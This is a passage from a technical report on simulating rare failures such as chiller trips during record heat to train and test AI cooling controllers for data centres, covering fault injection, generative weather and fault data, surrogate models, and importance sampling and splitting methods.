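where *W* is now the power of the whole system and α is about 1,000 kW. Using no power scores 1, and using 1,000 kW scores 0.5. In the easiest exercise the learner chooses the number of chillers with no temperature limit, so the best answer is to run none. A medium one adds random outdoor temperatures and a limit on the supply water, and the best number becomes one or two, depending on conditions. Of three algorithms tested, only one, called DMPO, found the best policy for the medium exercise. The published results do not include the hardest exercise, in which the learner controls all eight settings.

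None of the exercises includes a chiller failure, although the software that changes the weather can also change the plant. The exercises would need some changes to cover emergencies. Each one ends as soon as a hard limit is broken, which teaches the learner to avoid overheating but gives it no practice in cooling a plant that is already too hot. The test runs also lasted only ten steps, or 50 minutes if each step covers five minutes, which is shorter than many recoveries.

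### Simulating a chiller trip in record heat

An example with illustrative figures shows what has to change to create a rare state. A plant has three chillers, a server load of 3,000 kW and chilled water supplied at 13 °C. Its loop holds 20 tonnes of water.

| Input or parameter | Ordinary hot day | Trip in record heat |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor wet-bulb temperature | 24 °C | 30 °C |
| Most heat each working chiller can remove | 1,200 kW | 1,100 kW |
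| Number of chillers running | 3 | 2 from 15:00 |
| Compressor power of the third chiller | Set by its control loop | 0 from 15:00 |
| Water valve on the third chiller | Open | Closes over 60 seconds |
| Earliest restart of the third chiller | Not needed | 15:30 |
| Server heat | 3,000 kW | 3,000 kW |

The engineer runs the simulation and reads the temperatures of the chilled water, condenser water and server inlets, the flow through each working chiller, and the compressor power. The most important output is the time at which any of these values first passes its limit.

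After the trip, the two remaining chillers remove at most 2,200 kW, so 800 kW of heat stays in the loop. The water's heat capacity is 83,800 kJ per degree, so it warms by 0.57 °C a minute and reaches 20 °C in about 12 minutes. After the same trip on the ordinary hot day, 600 kW stays in the loop and the water takes about 16 minutes to reach 20 °C. Record heat without a trip causes no warming, because three chillers can still remove 3,300 kW. At a server load of 2,300 kW, the chillers could handle either event alone but not both together.

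These results depend on details that a log may never have recorded. If the valve on the failed chiller sticks open, a third of the water passes through without being cooled. With return water at 19 °C, the mixed supply quickly rises to 15 °C even though the other two chillers still deliver water at 13 °C. If each working chiller can remove only 1,000 kW in record heat, the loop reaches 20 °C in under ten minutes instead of 12. The engineer can calculate the warming rate from conservation of energy, but only with a capacity figure from the manufacturer or a test.

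### Fault models in existing tools

EnergyPlus' *Group – Operational Faults* lists four types of ready-made faults: faulty sensors in systems that cool with outdoor air, inaccurate thermostats and humidistats, dirt or scale on equipment, and faulty sensors on plant equipment. The user sets the size of the fault and provides one schedule to switch it on and off and another to change its severity over time.

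A fouling factor of 0.8 leaves a chiller with 80% of its normal capacity. Raising the severity to 1.2 reduces this to 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. If the chiller still has capacity to spare, the only visible effect is higher power use. EnergyPlus lets the user set a fixed error for the temperature sensor on a chiller's supply water. If the sensor reads 2 °C too low and the setpoint is 13 °C, the control loop will supply water at 15 °C. A controller trained with this fault could learn not to rely on a normal water-temperature reading while the servers are warming.

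Most of the four types are faults that waste energy for months, which suits the manual's stated purposes of planning building upgrades and finding poor operation, but none is a sudden breakdown. To simulate an abrupt stop, engineers can use the controls in EnergyPlus's *Group System Availability Managers*, which turn a whole air or water loop on or off. To disable a single chiller, they can schedule its water setpoint at a value such as 100 °C, so it never has to run. This reproduces the loss of capacity, but because the control loops are idealised, the first minutes after the trip may still look too orderly. A Modelica model suits those minutes better because the engineer can include restart delays and valve movement.

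*Onnes* (2026) has a more systematic way to inject faults. It simulates the extremely cold refrigeration systems that quantum computers need. The program first calculates the healthy temperatures. It then adds heat from a chosen moment, according to the type and severity of the fault, and changes the flow and pressure to match. A leak and a blockage both reduce the flow, but they raise the pressure at different points. Finally, it adds noise, missing readings and sensors stuck at the end of their range. A single random seed determines every random choice, so other researchers can reproduce the same fault exactly. The simulator tests whether AI agents can diagnose faults, so it does not show how a controller would handle them.

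Similar tools for data centres are still in development. Penn State describes a project to build an open virtual testbed for cascading failures and cyber-attacks in data-centre cooling. The project also aims to test detection methods on physical equipment connected to a simulation. A separate Penn State controller uses a model that includes the operating limits of cooling hardware. According to Tomorrow's World Today, the team tested it on a simulated data centre in hot, humid Houston. The article does not mention equipment failures.

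### Meta's training method

Meta's controller sets how much air the supply fans send into a data hall. Training starts from states that sensors recorded in Meta's data centres. For each state, the software tries different airflows in a physics-based simulator, which predicts the next state and the reward. The software then trains the policy on the state–action pairs with the best rewards.

Suppose the simulator starts from a recorded afternoon and predicts that 80% of the usual airflow would overheat the cold aisle but 90% would not. By the cube law, 90% of the airflow needs 73% of the usual fan power. The software would store 90% as the action for the policy to copy in similar states. Trying the unsafe 80% does no harm, because only the simulated hall overheats.

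By the same cube law, reducing the airflow by about 7% would produce the pilot's 20% saving in fan energy. Temperatures stayed within specification during the pilot. That saving and the 4% cut in water use were measured at a real site, so they are good evidence that a policy trained in a simulator can work in ordinary conditions.

Meta says that the simulator lets it train the controller on "all possible scenarios" and that this improves reliability in outlier events. It published no test of that claim. Its charts show a week of airflow settings, a temperature record and the savings at different supply-air temperatures. Meta checked the simulator against a severe winter storm in Texas, but that comparison did not include the learned controller.

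The method also depends on which states engineers give it. Logged states include few or no equipment failures. Meta adds simulated conditions that have not yet occurred in its data centres, but does not list them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy has trained with a failed fan wall or a broken misting system.

### DCVerse: checking actions in a digital twin

Zhang and colleagues built the twin for their DCVerse system in EnergyPlus, using a real data centre's layout and equipment specifications. They then calibrated it by choosing the parameters θ that minimise

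Σ ( measured value − value predicted with θ )²

over historical data. To speed this up, they ran EnergyPlus with many different setpoints and fitted a faster approximation to the results. After calibration, average errors on six main measurements ranged from 0.5% to 2.9%.

DCVerse stores policies trained with different algorithms and settings, along with a record of the conditions each one suits, its goals and its past performance. At every decision, stored policies propose actions. The software simulates these in the digital twin, corrects any that are unsafe, and selects the best. A plant operator can then approve or change the selected action, or choose a conservative policy instead.

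A store of this kind could include a policy trained for a failed chiller. However, in the published case study the team kept only policies that saved energy and met the service limits. An emergency policy that runs every fan at full speed could use too much power to meet these criteria, so it would need a separate test.

The 4.09% energy saving comes from simulations in the twin, although the paper's abstract describes case studies on a real cooling system. The policy that achieved it controlled both the air handlers and the chilled-water temperature, while a policy that controlled only the air handlers saved 3.08%. The better policy chose colder chilled water, which increased chiller power but reduced pumping power by more. Server-inlet air stayed within 18–27 °C throughout, and relative humidity within 30–60%.

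Zhang and colleagues report no fault tests. The twin could have difficulty with a real failure because it constantly recalibrates to new sensor data. If one of three chillers fails and the twin still models all three as running, it may match the warmer water by lowering the estimated efficiency of all of them. Its next few predictions might be reasonable, but later ones would be wrong again as soon as the failed chiller restarted. To avoid this, the twin would need to receive the chiller's actual status or include failure as a possible explanation when it recalibrates.

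### LC-Opt: a simulator based on Frontier

Naug and colleagues' LC-Opt extends Oak Ridge's Modelica model of Frontier. A text file lists the cabinets, coolant distribution units, pumps, valves and towers. Software turns the list into a Modelica model, and then into a program that common machine-learning tools can run. At each step, the program takes the weather, the heat from each group of servers and the controller's settings, and returns the server temperatures and the cooling towers' power use.

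The main comparison used five cabinets and two towers, with loads and weather that the controllers had not trained on. Conventional rules kept the server groups between 20 and 40 °C for 76.9% of the time, and the towers drew 237 kW. The best learned controller kept them in range for 95.6% of the time, and the towers drew 207 kW. Results varied greatly with the controller's design and training algorithm. A version that adjusted the coolant's temperature and flow but not the valves kept the servers in range only 64.9% of the time, and the best design dropped to 84.3% when the team trained it with a different algorithm.

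The best controller also worked on larger simulated plants without retraining. With 25 cabinets and four towers, it kept temperatures in range 92.6% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the rules, and used about 20% less tower power. With 15 cabinets and two towers, it used slightly more power than the rules.

These tests changed the size of the plant but left all its equipment working. Naug and colleagues plan to add a wider variety of weather and AI workloads. The simulator could also represent some faults with little extra work. For example, the valve openings in a cabinet must add up to 1, so an engineer could imitate a stuck valve by holding one opening at 0.1 and letting the controller divide the remaining 0.9.

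### Training with injected faults in 2026

Many researchers prepare controllers for unfamiliar conditions with domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's parameters between training runs. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for building climate control. The method varies how rooms heat up and cool down, and samples related parameters jointly so that the combinations stay realistic. It aims for a controller that works in many different buildings, which is a different problem from handling a chiller failure.

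*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* tests sudden load changes with all equipment working. It simulates six racks for 20 minutes at a time, in two-second steps, with new jobs, bursts of power and drifting room temperatures occurring together. The controller is notified of each job 20–60 seconds before it starts, but its valves take 40 seconds to respond, so about half the jobs start before the extra coolant arrives.

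The closest example of training with breakdowns comes from robotics. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) trained simulated four-legged and humanoid robots with random faults in their motors, bodies or surroundings, and the policy had no information about which fault was present. This improved average performance across the faults, but in some cases the policy did worse than one trained only on robots without faults. A policy trained to handle many faults may respond less precisely to a particular one. An operator should therefore compare the two kinds of training for each important failure, because the average could improve while the response to a chiller trip gets worse.

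Each fault in that training also lasted the whole run. A chiller usually fails while the plant is running, so training for chiller failures would need faults that start at different times and sometimes clear before the run ends.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* reports that simplified assumptions about server load or building occupancy inflate a controller's simulated results, and that field performance has declined when conditions changed over time.

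More realistic training takes a lot of computing. The four-legged robot needed three million steps. At ten seconds a step, one copy of DeepMind's plant model would take 347 days to run that many, and 100 copies would take about three and a half days. Each additional fault, weather pattern or load profile could add to the total, which is one reason researchers replace slow equations with faster learned approximations.

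## Generating rare conditions with learned models

Generative simulation uses models fitted to data to produce sequences that no plant has recorded. To simulate a chiller trip in record heat, one model could generate the hot afternoon's weather and the computing load, another the readings that the failing chiller sends to the control system, and a third the resulting rise in water temperature. A language model could turn an engineer's description of the event into a file that a simulator can run. The evidence for generated weather is much better than for generated plant failures.

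### Weather and computing load

A learned weather model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state a few hours later, and then repeats the process from its own prediction. Each run needs little computing, so researchers can run the model thousands of times from slightly different starting states. The hottest runs in this set, called an ensemble, show how bad a heatwave could have become.

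Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, studied how much hotter the summer of 2023 could have been. They used 29 neural networks trained on a reconstruction of global weather from 1979 to 2016. For each day from June to August 2023, they produced 7,424 forecasts of 15 days each. The real temperature fell outside the range of these forecasts for 0.6% of the observed heat extremes, compared with 5.8% for a conventional ensemble of 50 forecasts made by solving the equations of the atmosphere.

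Much of this advantage comes from size, because the learned ensemble had nearly 150 times as many members as the small ensemble and similar forecast skill. Risser and colleagues also compared the generated heat extremes with a statistical extrapolation from the small ensemble. Across 30% of the world's land, the generated extremes were outside the range the extrapolation predicted. No observation can confirm those values, since the hotter summers never happened. The networks also receive no direct information about the land surface, although soil moisture helped intensify the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

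Researchers disagree about whether learned models can generally predict record-breaking weather. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reviews 73 studies, only a handful of which deal explicitly with records. In a global comparison it describes, learned models mostly beat a leading physics-based model across all forecasts but did worse on record-breaking events. Their errors grew with the margin by which an event broke the old record.

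Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that such comparisons are unfair because they mostly test models that give a single forecast and learn by minimising squared error. This training makes the models predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38 °C or 44 °C, 41 °C minimises the expected squared error, so the model never predicts 44 °C. An ensemble of forecasts can include both temperatures.

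Wessel and colleagues compared a physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles, using heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were above every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the learned ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but the learned ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms. *Beyond the record* (2026) likewise proposes judging a forecast by whether it gives a record a meaningful probability, even if its average stays within the historical range.

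A record in this sense is the highest temperature since 1979 for one place, month and hour, so it could be a temperature at six o'clock on a January morning that would hardly strain a chiller. For a plant with cooling towers, an engineer also needs the humidity at the same time to calculate the wet-bulb temperature. Risser and colleagues' ensemble has one value every six hours for grid cells up to about 28 km wide. An engineer would have to fill in the hours between and allow for local effects, such as warm exhaust air from the site itself.

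There is also evidence that learned models can fail on events more extreme than those in their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a weather model that was trained without the strongest tropical cyclones and then could not forecast Category 5 storms. To test its own rainfall generator, the study withheld all 96 storm windows beyond a chosen limit of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, because a random split would have left similar storms in the training data. A generator of heatwaves for cooling studies could be tested the same way, by withholding the hottest days.

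Another method starts from a real event and works backwards from the desired outcome. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that can calculate how each small change in the starting state affects the result. They adjusted the state before Hurricane Fiona in 2022 until the simulated storm followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012. The simulated storm was also stronger, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The same approach might turn an ordinary hot week into a severe one at a particular site, but the paper covers only cyclones.

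Researchers have studied computing load less, partly because operators publish little detailed power data. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) generates power traces for servers that run language models. Its training data cover seven models on two generations of processors, with power recorded every 250 milliseconds at seven request rates from 0.125 to 4 requests a second. The tests use traces excluded from training but recorded at the same seven rates, so they don't show whether the generator would be accurate during a surge to eight requests a second.

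*GPU-to-Grid* (2026) simulates a 5 MW data centre with 900 servers by adding up measured traces with randomly shifted start times. The shifts represent independently arriving requests and prevent unrealistically sharp jumps in the total. For cooling, however, a sharp jump may be the event to simulate. If each server's draw rises by 3 kW, a simultaneous start adds 2.7 MW at once, while random starts spread over ten minutes add only about 4.5 kW a second. A trace generator meant to cover large training jobs would have to keep the servers' start times aligned.

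### Synthetic fault records

Most generators of fault data serve diagnosis. They produce extra examples for a classifier, a program that reads the sensors and names the fault. Many recent ones are diffusion models, which learn by removing noise from real records. During training, the software mixes a scaled sensor reading *x* with random noise *ε*:

*x*(noisy) = √α · *x* + √(1 − α) · *ε*

A neural network receives the noisy value, the noise level and a label such as "condenser fouling", and learns to predict *ε*. With α = 0.64, a reading of 1.5 and noise of −0.5 give a noisy value of 0.9, for which the network should predict −0.5. To create a new record, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps, with the label steering the result. In a generative adversarial network, by contrast, one network produces records, another is trained to distinguish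 them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other.

Many chiller studies rely on one laboratory data set, ASHRAE's project 1043-RP. Engineers introduced seven faults into a 316 kW chiller, each at four levels of severity, and ran it under 27 operating conditions. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis of Chillers Based on Multi-scale Domain Generative Networks*, used these data to imitate a common problem, in which an operator has fault records from only one operating condition. In simplified form, their generator minimises

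(error in recognising the fault) − (distance from the original records)

The generator's training objective has two terms. The subtracted term rewards records that look unlike the originals, and the other keeps the fault recognisable. A classifier then learns what the original and generated records have in common. It identified the fault correctly in up to 98.19% of cases under operating conditions absent from its training data.

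The team repeated the test on a working chiller in a Chinese metro system, using data from three days with a compressor fault and treating each day as one operating condition. Average accuracy was 80.83%, although the classifier only had to tell a faulty chiller from a healthy one. An existing method did better in three of the six tests. In both data sets, the training records already contained the fault, so the generator had to supply only a new operating condition.

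Generated records help most when real ones are scarce. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Fault diagnosis method for data imbalance in chiller systems based on CWGAN-GP*, generated samples with an adversarial network and used two classifiers to discard poor ones. With 20 real fault samples, accuracy rose by 7.56% to 81.58%. With 50, it rose by only 2.34%, to 91.89%. For air-handling units, *End-to-end residual learning embedded ACWGAN for AHU FDD with limited fault data* reports gains in the F1 score, which counts both missed faults and false alarms, of at least 4.83% and 1.33% on two data sets with 50 real fault samples. Yan, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *A stable, reliable and interpretable diffusion model for HVAC FDD*, report accuracy gains of up to 11–13% on three building systems with very few fault records.

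All these methods need some examples of the fault. *FaultDiffusion* (2025) reduces the number needed by training a model on plentiful normal records, then adjusting it with a few faulty ones. Thompson, Sommers and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Data Augmentation for Predictive Maintenance using Diffusion*, try to do without any from the target machine. They train their generator on records of some ball bearings run until they fail, but only on the healthy first 30% of the others' lives. Labels identify the bearing and mark each record as healthy or faulty. The team then generates faulty records for a bearing that had only healthy records in the training data. The method assumes that similar machines degrade in similar ways.

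Even an accurate fault record is of limited use for training a controller, because it shows only what happened under the controls in force at the time. Training also requires information about what would have happened under different control actions. In the ASHRAE project, each operating condition ran for at least 30 minutes until the chiller settled. The data therefore describe a chiller running steadily with a gradual fault, such as scale in the condenser. They can help software detect that fault, but they do not cover the minutes after a sudden trip, when the controller's actions matter most.

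### Learning how the plant responds

A world model is a transition model run repeatedly on its own predictions, so that a controller can train in it as it would in a simulator. Because each prediction starts from the last, small errors can build up. If every five-minute step makes the predicted water temperature another 0.1 °C too low, the prediction is 1.2 °C too low after an hour. The controller would then train on a plant that looks safer than the real one.

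*DCoPilot* (2026) builds a model of a whole data centre from learned models of its parts, such as air-cooling units and a cooling tower. Each part's model learns from operational data, and engineers can connect the parts in new ways, which could let them represent a site with an extra tower. The combined model doesn't show how a tower behaves when its fan breaks unless the operational data include that fault.

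Other learned models, called surrogates, replace a slow simulator instead of a plant. A surrogate learns from the simulator's results, so its training data can include states that no operator would allow, but it also inherits any error in the simulator.

Sarkar, Guillen-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Fast 3D Surrogate Modeling for Data Center Thermal Management*, trained surrogates at Hewlett Packard Enterprise on nearly 10,000 CFD runs. Each run took 11 to 35 minutes, so running them in sequence would have taken 76 to 243 days. Each surrogate divides a hall into 15 cm cubes and predicts the temperature in every cube from the server power, fan speeds and temperature settings at each location.

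The team trained the networks on seven layouts, at server workloads of 25%, 60% and 90%, and tested them on an eighth. The best network had an average error of 1.89 °C, and 1.80 °C in the hottest tenth of the hall. It made a prediction in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for CFD. However, its average error is nearly as large as the 2 °C gap between a 25 °C supply setpoint and the 27 °C recommended limit. Many of the errors occurred near cooling units and at the cabinets' cold-air inlets, where the limit applies.

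A more demanding test changes one part of a room and checks whether the surrogate predicts the effect. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SCANO*, simulated 500 data-centre rooms with 18 to 273 servers and two to six cooling units. They used 400 rooms for training, 50 for tuning and 50 for testing. In ten of the test rooms, they also ran CFD again after doubling the power of one rack or halving the airflow of one cooling unit, which made 20 pairs of results. The surrogate's response error is

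‖ predicted change − true change ‖ / ‖ true change ‖

A perfect prediction scores 0, and a model that predicts no change at all scores 1.

The rooms have about a million cells each, too many for some networks to process at once during training, so researchers train on samples of each room. A typical sample in this study held about 40% of the cells but only a third of the server outlets, so a network could easily miss the one cooling unit whose airflow had changed. Li and colleagues' additions give every layer of the network information about all the surfaces, weighted by area, and make its summary of the room independent of the sample. The table compares the existing network Transolver with SCANO, the team's own design, and with a version of the existing network AB-UPT that includes both additions.

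| | Transolver | SCANO | AB-UPT with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error across the whole room | 0.457 | 0.395 | 0.373 |
| Response error, rack power doubled | 0.718 | 0.643 | 0.608 |
| Response error, cooling airflow halved | 0.854 | 0.400 | 0.399 |
| Average error at server inlets | 1.53 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.04 °C |

Transolver's error across the room was only about 16% higher than SCANO's, but its response error for the weakened cooling unit was more than twice as high. On average it did little better than predicting no change, because it failed in some training runs. An engineer who compared only the room-wide errors would have missed this. Even the better surrogates had response errors of 40% for the cooling unit and more than 60% for the rack.

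This is the closest test of a surrogate on a partial cooling failure in a data hall, but its predictions were checked against CFD rather than measurements from a real room. The training data also included 200 changes of the same two kinds in other rooms, so the test covered new rooms but no new kinds of fault. All the results are steady states, which show how hot a room eventually becomes but not how many minutes the staff have to respond.

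SCANO's speed also depends on the task. The calculation itself takes 0.6 seconds. For a new room, preparing the mesh and other inputs brings the total to 467 seconds, compared with 1,136 seconds for CFD. An operator studying one hall would not have to repeat most of that preparation. Li and colleagues calculate that the time saved makes up for the training time after about 120 rooms, or about 1,200 if generating the training data is included.

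Some surrogates also have physical rules built into their training. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (2025) does this for a hall with one cold aisle and two hot aisles. The model receives each cooling unit's position, supply temperature and airflow, and information about the servers. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) uses thermodynamics and the laws that relate fan and pump speed to flow and power. Such rules still apply in states with no training data, as they do in a physics-based simulator.

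### Language models that write simulator files

EnergyPlus reads a long text file that lists a building's walls, equipment, schedules and control rules. Writing this file by hand takes skill and time, which limits how many scenarios an engineer can try. *Exploring Gen-AI applications in building research and industry* (2024) describes EPlus-LLM, a language model fine-tuned to turn plain descriptions of buildings into these files. The descriptions can specify a building's shape, occupancy and equipment loads. The software then runs EnergyPlus and returns the results.

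Newer systems divide the work among several agents. *From Transformers to Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which one agent prepares the description, a second identifies the objects in it, a third writes them in EnergyPlus's format, and a fourth corrects errors. *AutoEnergyDesign* (2026) cites a system whose agents extract data from design drawings, build the model, and set up a search that adjusts its parameters.

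These tools were developed for buildings in general, and the reviews report no test on a data-centre failure. A file can run without errors and still describe the wrong event. Suppose an engineer asks for a chiller trip at 15:00, and the language model stops that chiller from cooling but leaves its valve open. The simulation then mixes uncooled water into the supply, as in the earlier example of a stuck valve. To catch such mistakes, an engineer has to compare the valve, the restart time and the control rules with the intended event.

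Vendors are already promoting the idea of asking about failures in plain language. In RCR Wireless News, an executive at Cadence, which builds digital twins for data centres, gave the example of asking what would happen if a site lost mains power. Surrogates trained beforehand would answer almost instantly. An executive at another company warned in the same article that a language model working from bad data can make mistakes while sounding confident, and neither executive gave test results.

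### Two models that fit the same log

The main objection to generated data is that a model cannot learn from a log what the log does not contain. Consider a hall where the cooling system normally removes as much heat as the servers produce. Two models describe how much heat it removes, in kilowatts, at a server load *Q*:

Model A: cooling = *Q*

Model B: cooling = the smaller of *Q* and 600

The log contains no loads above 450 kW. Models A and B make identical predictions up to that load, so they fit every record equally well. At 700 kW, model A predicts a steady temperature, while model B predicts that 100 kW of heat stays in the hall. With the heat capacity of 11,200 kJ per degree from the earlier example, the hall would warm by about 0.54 °C a minute under model B, going from 25 to 32 °C in 13 minutes.

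Bayes' rule shows why a longer log of the same kind doesn't help:

P(A | log) / P(B | log) = [ P(log | A) / P(log | B) ] · [ P(A) / P(B) ]

The first ratio on the right is 1 because both models give the log the same probability, so the log doesn't change an engineer's prior beliefs about A and B. A neural network's prediction at 700 kW also depends on its design and training, not on evidence about the plant. If the network happens to extend the straight line, it can generate a million records at 700 kW with no overheating, and a controller trained on them would learn to treat that load as safe.

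The data-processing inequality in information theory is a general form of this result. If a generator learns about a plant only from its log, its output cannot contain more information about the plant than the log does. Generated records can still make a small data set easier for a classifier to learn from, which may explain the gains with 20 real fault samples. *A fault diagnosis method based on an improved diffusion model* also cautions that generated samples cannot reproduce the full complexity of real faults or completely replace real samples.

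### Where new information can come from

A generator can use the manufacturer's data sheet and commissioning tests as well as the plant's own log. The data sheet gives a maximum capacity of 600 kW, which rules out model A. A commissioning test with heaters at 650 kW also rules it out, since model A predicts no warming in that test and model B predicts about 2.7 °C in ten minutes. The published descriptions of the fault generators above mention neither source, so it is still an assumption that these sources are useful for generating data.

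Physical laws are the best-supported source, and in the simulated Safari experiments they made up for the missing records of unsafe states. However, they do not settle every question. For example, conservation of energy would not help choose between models A and B, because both obey it. The models differ in how much heat the equipment can remove, which depends on the particular equipment.

There is some direct evidence that fault data carry over between machines. Mukhopadhyay (2024) found that diagnostic methods trained on ASHRAE's laboratory data could recognise two faults on a different, smaller chiller. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Study on a Fault Diagnosis Method for Heterogeneous Chiller Units*, transferred knowledge from the same laboratory chiller to one with another type of compressor. The first chiller had more than 60 sensor measurements and the second just over 20, so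 their method converts both sets to a common form, then adjusts the result using a small amount of data from the second chiller. They report higher accuracy than existing methods for common faults under conventional operating conditions. Both studies concern fault recognition, so they do not show that one chiller's response to a control action predicts another's.

Maintenance staff can also know things that are not in the log. For a steel rolling mill, *Physics-Enhanced Orthogonal Sensing for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Rolling Mills* combined operators' reports with a few fault recordings to define three types of fault. It then altered normal sensor signals to imitate these faults. The altered signals add information if the operators described the faults correctly, but a test on those signals cannot show whether they did.

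A generator can also combine known causes in new ways. The weather ensembles give some support for this, because they produced temperatures above the historical record from atmospheric processes that the networks had learned in less extreme weather. For a plant, the result depends on how the generator combines the causes. At a load of 2,300 kW, the earlier plant with three chillers could handle record heat or a chiller trip, but not both. Neither event warms the water by itself, so a generator that adds the two recorded effects predicts no warming when they coincide, when 100 kW of heat would actually stay in the loop and warm the water by about 0.07 °C a minute.

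A generative model that represents capacity and load separately can get a combination of the two right even if it has never seen that combination, whereas a model that has learned only temperature patterns may not. The difference comes from the structure engineers build into the model and the capacity figures they supply.

There is little direct evidence from data centres. None of the studies above trained a cooling controller on generated failures and then measured its performance during a real failure. The best results for data halls compare one simulation with another, and the chiller studies test diagnosis rather than control. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes learned cooling controllers' sensitivity to changed scenarios as a documented but unresolved problem.

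### Comparison with driving

Developers of self-driving vehicles also have few recordings of the most dangerous events. They generate or edit scenes, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van in heavy snow, and use them to train the driving software or test its reactions. Pedestrians, parked vans and heavy snow may each be common in the recordings even if the combination is not.

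This approach carries over best to weather and computing load. A heatwave changes the surroundings of a working cooling plant, much as snow does for a car. A failed chiller is more like a burst tyre, because it changes how the machine responds to its controls. Simulating realistic weather therefore doesn't show how a plant behaves when one of its three chillers has failed.

Driving also has advantages that cooling lacks. A manufacturer can pool recordings from many nearly identical cars, while data centres differ in their equipment, pipes and control rules. People can often spot an impossible street scene, but a wrong pressure reading may look as plausible as a correct one. Engineers can check whether generated temperatures, flows and heat loads balance, although model A would pass that check too.

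## Choosing which rare conditions to simulate

A simulator can produce far more rare conditions than anyone has time to run. If 30 components can each fail, there are 435 possible pairs of faults and 4,060 sets of three, before counting the weather, the load or the order of events. Engineers have to choose which of these to simulate and how much weight to give each, both when testing a controller and when training one.

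### Why random sampling fails

The simplest approach is to draw weather, load and faults at their natural frequencies, run the simulator many times and count how often the servers overheat. If each run fails with probability *p*, the measured share of failures after *N* runs has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Dividing this by *p* gives the relative error *d*, so the number of runs needed is

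*N* ≈ (1 − *p*) / (*p* · *d*²)

Estimating a failure probability of 0.00001 with a relative error of 10% by simple random sampling takes ten million runs, of which only about 100 would fail. DeepMind's plant model takes two minutes to simulate an hour, so ten million one-hour runs would take 38 years on one copy of the program.

A small sample of simulations will often contain no failures, which is weak evidence of safety. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 2,000 random simulations of a commercial self-driving truck without a collision. When *N* runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*N*, so the truck could still crash in as many as one in 670 such situations. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) concludes that plain random sampling cannot provide the guarantees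 that highly reliable systems need.

### Drawing failures more often

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and then corrects for the change. If *f*(*x*) is the natural likelihood of a sequence of events *x*, and *g*(*x*) is its likelihood in the altered simulator, each failure counts with a weight of *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*):

estimated failure probability = (1/*N*) · Σ *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), summed over the runs that fail

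In the ideal case, the alteration raises the failure rate from 0.00001 to 0.1 and every failure has the same weight, 0.0001. Applying the sample-size formula to the new rate shows that achieving a 10% error takes (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 · 0.01) = 900 runs, which can be completed in 30 hours instead of 38 years. About 90 runs fail, so the estimate is about 90 × 0.0001/900 = 0.00001, which matches the true probability.

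In practice, the weights vary, so more runs are needed. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the best possible altered sampling distribution would remove the sampling error entirely. It would draw only failures, in proportion to their natural likelihood, but choosing it requires knowing in advance which runs fail. Practical methods estimate it from failures already found, and they need many of them.

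The method can badly underestimate risk when the altered simulator misses one of the ways a plant can fail. Suppose chiller trips cause overheating with a probability of 0.000006 per run and pump failures with a probability of 0.000004. If engineers make chiller trips more frequent but leave out pump failures, the estimate settles at 0.000006 instead of about 0.00001, and more runs shrink its error bars without correcting it.

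Making the pump failures too rare is almost as bad. If they occur at a hundredth of their natural rate, 900 runs will almost certainly contain none. If one did appear, its weight of 100 would raise the estimate to about 0.11, some 11,000 times the true value. Drawing a tenth of the runs from the natural distribution prevents such jumps by capping every weight at 10. But it does little to find the missing failures, which are as rare in those runs as in reality.

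*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured this kind of omission. It tested the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts sampling towards the worst runs found. The method produced many unlikely crashes and scored 0.24 for coverage of known crashes, compared with 0.43 for a diffusion model. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) also notes that an efficient sampler often has to cover several kinds of failure.

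### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting keeps the natural probabilities unchanged and uses more computing time on runs that move closer to failure. Suppose a plant supplies water at 13 °C and fails at 23 °C. Engineers set levels at 15, 17, 19, 21 and 23 °C and start 1,000 runs. If 100 of them reach 15 °C, the software saves the state of each at that moment, makes ten copies of it, and continues every copy with new random weather, load and faults. It repeats this at each level. If a tenth of the runs reach the next level each time, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

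This takes 5,000 runs, most of them shortened because they start partway through. The relative error is at least about 21%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 22,500 runs, while random sampling would need more than 400 times as many. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) examines an adaptive version, in which the software sets the levels as it goes so that a fixed share of runs passes each one.

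Splitting works well when a plant approaches failure gradually and the level measures how close it is. Water temperature is a reasonable measure for a heatwave combined with a rising load. It would probably be a poor one for a failure like Aurora's, which followed a mistake in draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The water might stay cold until the chillers failed, and by then the software would have dropped those runs at the first level.

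### Searching for the likeliest failure

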